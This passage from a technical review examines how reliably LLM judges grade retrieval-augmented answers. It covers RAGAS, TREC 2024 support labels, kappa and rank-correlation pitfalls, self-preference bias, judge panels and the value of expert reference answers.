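| GPT-4 | 92.4 | 88.9 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.8 | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.4 | 77.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 78.5 | 75.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.6 | 63.9 | 79.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 83.3 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.2 | 61.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.1 | 50.0 | 71.2 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 72.2 | 25.0 | 55.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 38.2 | 41.7 | 52.8 |

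Only three of the 16 versions should fail on faithfulness, so a judge that never failed an answer could pass 81% of the faithfulness tests. Only the GPT-4 models clearly scored higher than that. Two of those three versions contain citation errors, which leaves nine tests with a distorted fact. GPT-4o's lower overall score may be partly due to its prompts, which the researchers wrote for GPT-4.

Developers often choose a cheap judge because its scores correlate with those of a stronger one, but such a judge can still perform poorly on tests. The larger Prometheus 2 model was built from Mixtral 8x7B and trained to grade. On a separate set of 200 answers, its completeness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.43 for Mixtral's. Yet it passed only 25% of the completeness tests, while Mixtral passed 61%.

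Two judges can correlate perfectly and still disagree on every rating, because rank correlation depends only on order. If GPT-4 rates four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a cheaper judge rates them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is perfect although the judges give each answer a different rating. The cheaper judge would fail every test that requires a 5 for a flawless answer. RAGAS's first test, on the WikiEval dataset, had the same limitation because it checked only which of two answers scored higher.

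Training a judge on a stronger judge's output can also raise its overall pass rate without improving how well it assesses faithfulness. When Muller and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 of GPT-4's evaluations, the model's overall pass rate rose from 40% to 81%, but its faithfulness pass rate fell from 57% to 53%.

### Support judgments at TREC

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human graders on a much larger scale. TREC is a yearly evaluation of search technology, and NIST, the US standards agency, supplied the graders. The graders and GPT-4o judged sentences from 45 systems' answers, deciding whether the first passage each sentence cited gave it full, partial or no support.

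For 22 of the 36 questions, the people worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. These are the labels for the resulting 6,742 sentences:

| Label | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

GPT-4o's labels matched the human graders' 56% of the time. Chance alone would give 34%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. Many of the disagreements concern partial support. Merging "partial" with "none", which suits a developer who only wants to know whether a sentence is fully grounded, raises agreement to 74% and kappa to 0.47. GPT-4o still labeled as fully supported about 27% of the sentences that people had marked as not fully supported.

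For the other 14 questions, the people saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. Agreement rose to 72%, but this is poor evidence that GPT-4o was right, because a person who sees a plausible label may just accept it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls this the "rubber-stamping trap". The different questions may also account for some of the increase.

The human labels had errors too. Another person re-judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Among those from the first 22 questions, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original grader 31% of the time, and with neither in the rest. If the new labels and the labels on which GPT-4o and the original grader had agreed were all correct, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 78% and the original grader's about 70%. But the new labels could also be wrong, and this person was fairly generous, rating half of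 the disputed sentences as fully supported.

Human graders often missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One grader found no support for a sentence giving the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19, although the passage listed those ages. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or judged a sentence partially supported because the passage was on the same theme.

RAGAS would probably make similar mistakes with the same model, since its checking prompt also compares short pieces of text with a source. But splitting sentences into statements could help when a sentence is only partly supported, because the supported and unsupported statements are easier to label separately.

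GPT-4o and the human graders ranked the 45 systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79, despite their disagreements over individual sentences. As with ARES, the judge could rank systems well without grading single items reliably.

### Similar averages with weak agreement

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia et al., 2026) tested a chatbot that helps university students postpone exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. The groundedness scores cover only 39 questions because a filter blocked four malicious prompts before the chatbot retrieved any documents.

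| | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| People's average score | 1.632 | 1.240 |
| GPT-5.4's average score | 1.667 | 1.442 |
| Identical scores | 28 of 39 | 18 of 43 |
| Weighted kappa, GPT-5.4 and people | 0.400 | 0.144 |
| Weighted kappa, average over pairs of people | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, so when one grader gives a 2, a 1 from the other counts as half the disagreement of a 0. On groundedness, the two averages differed by only 0.035, but agreement on individual answers was well below the agreement between human graders.

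Averages can match in this way because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose people score four answers 2, 2, 0 and 0, and a judge scores them 0, 2, 2 and 0. Both average 1, but the judge has failed a good answer and passed a bad one, and its kappa is 0. A developer who compared only the averages would miss both errors. RAGAS has the same problem, and because it averages many small verdicts, errors can also cancel within each answer.

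GPT-5.4 also scored correctness 0.2 points higher than the human graders did. The tested chatbot ran on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, which is cheaper to host. When the researchers switched to a full-precision version on another service, the human correctness score rose from 1.240 to 1.434, but GPT-5.4's score rose much less. A university relying on GPT-5.4 as the judge would have underestimated how much correctness it lost by using the cheaper setup.

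For the full-precision version, kappa was 0.463 on correctness and 0.389 on groundedness. Farinas and colleagues suggest that the judge agrees with people more when the answers are better. That is possible, but they compared only two setups, and with 43 questions kappa could easily change by 0.2 by chance.

### Lenient and strict judges

LLM judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had an LLM judge grade GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. The judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of answers. It rejected 10.8% of all answers that the graders accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that they rejected. It therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, ten points below the human graders' figure. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found the same tendency in judges given only a reference answer.

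Many of the rejected legal answers were true but not specific enough, and the human graders accepted them. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instead instructs human graders to mark "December" incorrect if the reference is "December 20". The same judge could look too strict in one study and accurate in the other, so developers need to decide how specific an answer must be before comparing a judge with people. RAGAS's answer correctness metric gives a partial score instead of a yes-or-no decision, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

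Agreement also varies with the task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers matched a human annotator on 98% to 100% of a sample. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human grades on only 68.7% of 330 RAG answers, and Llama 3.1 8B on 54.2%. Counting "correct" and "incomplete" as one grade raised both models' agreement to about 84%, so Claude's advantage was entirely in deciding whether an answer was complete. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) also found that agreement varied widely across 20 datasets, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve it.

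Comparing a judge's agreement with a consensus to the agreement between two humans can make the judge seem closer to human performance than it is. *QuArch* (2025) reports that a Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge matched the experts' consensus on 89.4% of answers about computer architecture, while two experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. When the two experts disagreed, a third decided, so one of the two still matched the consensus. On average, each of the two therefore matched it on about 95.5% of answers. The judge differed from the consensus more than twice as often as they did, although the experts had an advantage because their own votes formed the consensus.

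Agreement also depends on how the judge assigns points. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* used judges to compare rules for choosing among a model's answers. In 29 of 48 comparisons, the errors of a DeepSeek judge using a five-point scale shifted the result in the opposite direction from the difference human graders had found. This happened in four comparisons when the judge only named the type of error and a fixed table assigned the points. RAGAS also uses a program to calculate the score, but this does not correct a wrong verdict on a statement.

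### Bias toward the judge's own family

An LLM judge might favor answers from its maker's products, perhaps because their style resembles its own. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) checked for this bias while comparing commercial RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, where all three researchers work. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded each answer against a reference, and the majority verdict decided the grade. In preliminary runs, GPT-5.4's vote tipped the verdict in favor of an OpenAI product in one of 544 cases. Leaving GPT-5.4 out did not change the ranking.

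This measure counts only decisive votes, so it misses any bias that the other judges outvoted or shared. The task also left little room for favoritism, because the RAG products were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they attempted, and the answers were short facts that a judge could easily compare with the reference.

Other recent studies have also found little bias. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) checked whether three judges were more lenient toward models from their own providers and found no meaningful effect. Farinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade seven models, including itself, and it ranked itself first. Judges from Google and Alibaba also ranked it first and gave it higher scores than it had given itself. Its lead was too small for the researchers to tell whether it was biased.

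A judge can also be biased against the model it was fine-tuned from. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a judge fine-tuned from a Qwen model wrongly marked down that model's answers more than any other model's.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that models were, on average, more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The gap was largest when they graded without a reference or with their own answer as the reference. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation may make the same mistake when checking it, so this self-preference may have little to do with style.

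RAGAS could share this bias if the same model writes the answers and checks the statements. RAGAS rewrites each answer as plain statements, which may hide the answer's style, but the model could still repeat its own misreading of a document when it checks them. None of these studies tested RAGAS for this bias.

### Panels of judges

In the commercial RAG study, the panel's final verdict rarely differed from Claude's own grade, and all three judges agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. The panel's main benefit appeared when usage limits left 815 gradings with missing votes. In 12 of these, the two remaining judges disagreed and a designated judge broke the tie. When the researchers later collected the missing votes, all 12 grades flipped, ten of them in favor of CustomGPT.ai. One judge's bias can therefore affect close cases, but these ties made up only about one in a thousand gradings.

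Groundedness is harder to judge, and a simple panel of judges can do worse at it than its best member. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models as judges of RAG answers. The table gives Kendall's tau between each method's groundedness scores and human scores.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
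| Weighted average, with weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

The proposed method, Jury-on-Demand, chooses a panel of judges for each answer. For each judge, the researchers trained a small model that uses features such as length and vocabulary to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a person's. The system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. For example, it can leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash when a long answer contains details that judge tends to miss.

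Most of the gain over the plain average came from learning fixed weights, which raised tau by 0.07. Choosing a new panel for each answer added another 0.03. Both methods need human-scored answers, so a developer can't use them before collecting some. What the system learned also transferred only partly to new subjects. The best judge changed with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at judging whether summaries were grounded but among the weakest at judging whether they were complete.

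Li and colleagues broke down some judges' results by answer length, and all of those judges did worse on longer answers. One reason was that more of the longer answers were partly grounded, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in particular gave too many of these full marks. RAGAS might do better with partly grounded answers because it checks each statement separately, but the researchers did not test it.

Panels help less if their members make the same mistakes. In the TREC study, Llama 3.1 405B re-judged the sentences on which GPT-4o and people had disagreed. For the questions that people had labelled from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the people. Choosing only disagreements exaggerates this contrast, since a label that matches GPT-4o's can't match the person's. Still, adding Llama to a panel would mostly have confirmed GPT-4o's labels. A developer could have several models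 vote on each RAGAS statement, but the vote wouldn't remove errors that the models share.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a model can grade answers to questions that it gets wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Three people graded each answer, and the researchers discarded the 14% without a clear verdict.

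One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects the 2023 accounts. The lease starts in April 2023 and has payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that mistakes the first payment for the year's expense could accept an answer of $3,000 and reject $7,875. If its prompt includes the reference answer, the judge only has to compare the given answer with it.

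The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts when the judge graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Judge knew the answer: no reference | Judge knew the answer: expert reference | Judge got it wrong: no reference | Judge got it wrong: its own answer as reference | Judge got it wrong: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
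| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. An expert reference raised each judge's kappa by at least 0.47. Difficulty alone can't explain the poor results. Although the questions a model gets wrong are usually harder, the same judges graded the same answers much better with the reference. Kappa also depends on the share of correct answers, which probably differed between hard and easy questions, so GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 doesn't mean that it judged the hard ones better.

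A reference answer helps a judge mainly by being correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges given its human-verified answers as references reached an average kappa of 0.61, close to the 0.69 they reached with expert references. Judges given a subtly wrong reference did worse than judges given none. A developer can therefore have a model draft the references and pay experts only to check them. A good reference can also improve agreement more than a stronger judge does, since Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert reference agreed with the experts better than GPT-4o did without one.

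GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Newer models should answer more of them correctly, but greater ability won't help with facts that changed after training.

This problem affects RAGAS's faithfulness metric and direct judges of groundedness less, because they can check answers against the facts in the context. A model can check a closing time of 5 o'clock against the museum's old page even if it has no other information about the museum's hours. But if the context contains the lease payments and the answer gives the year's expense, the model has to do the arithmetic, and a RAGAS checker that gets it wrong will reject a supported figure. RAGAS's answer correctness metric compares the answer with a reference, so it should benefit in the same way as the judges in this experiment.
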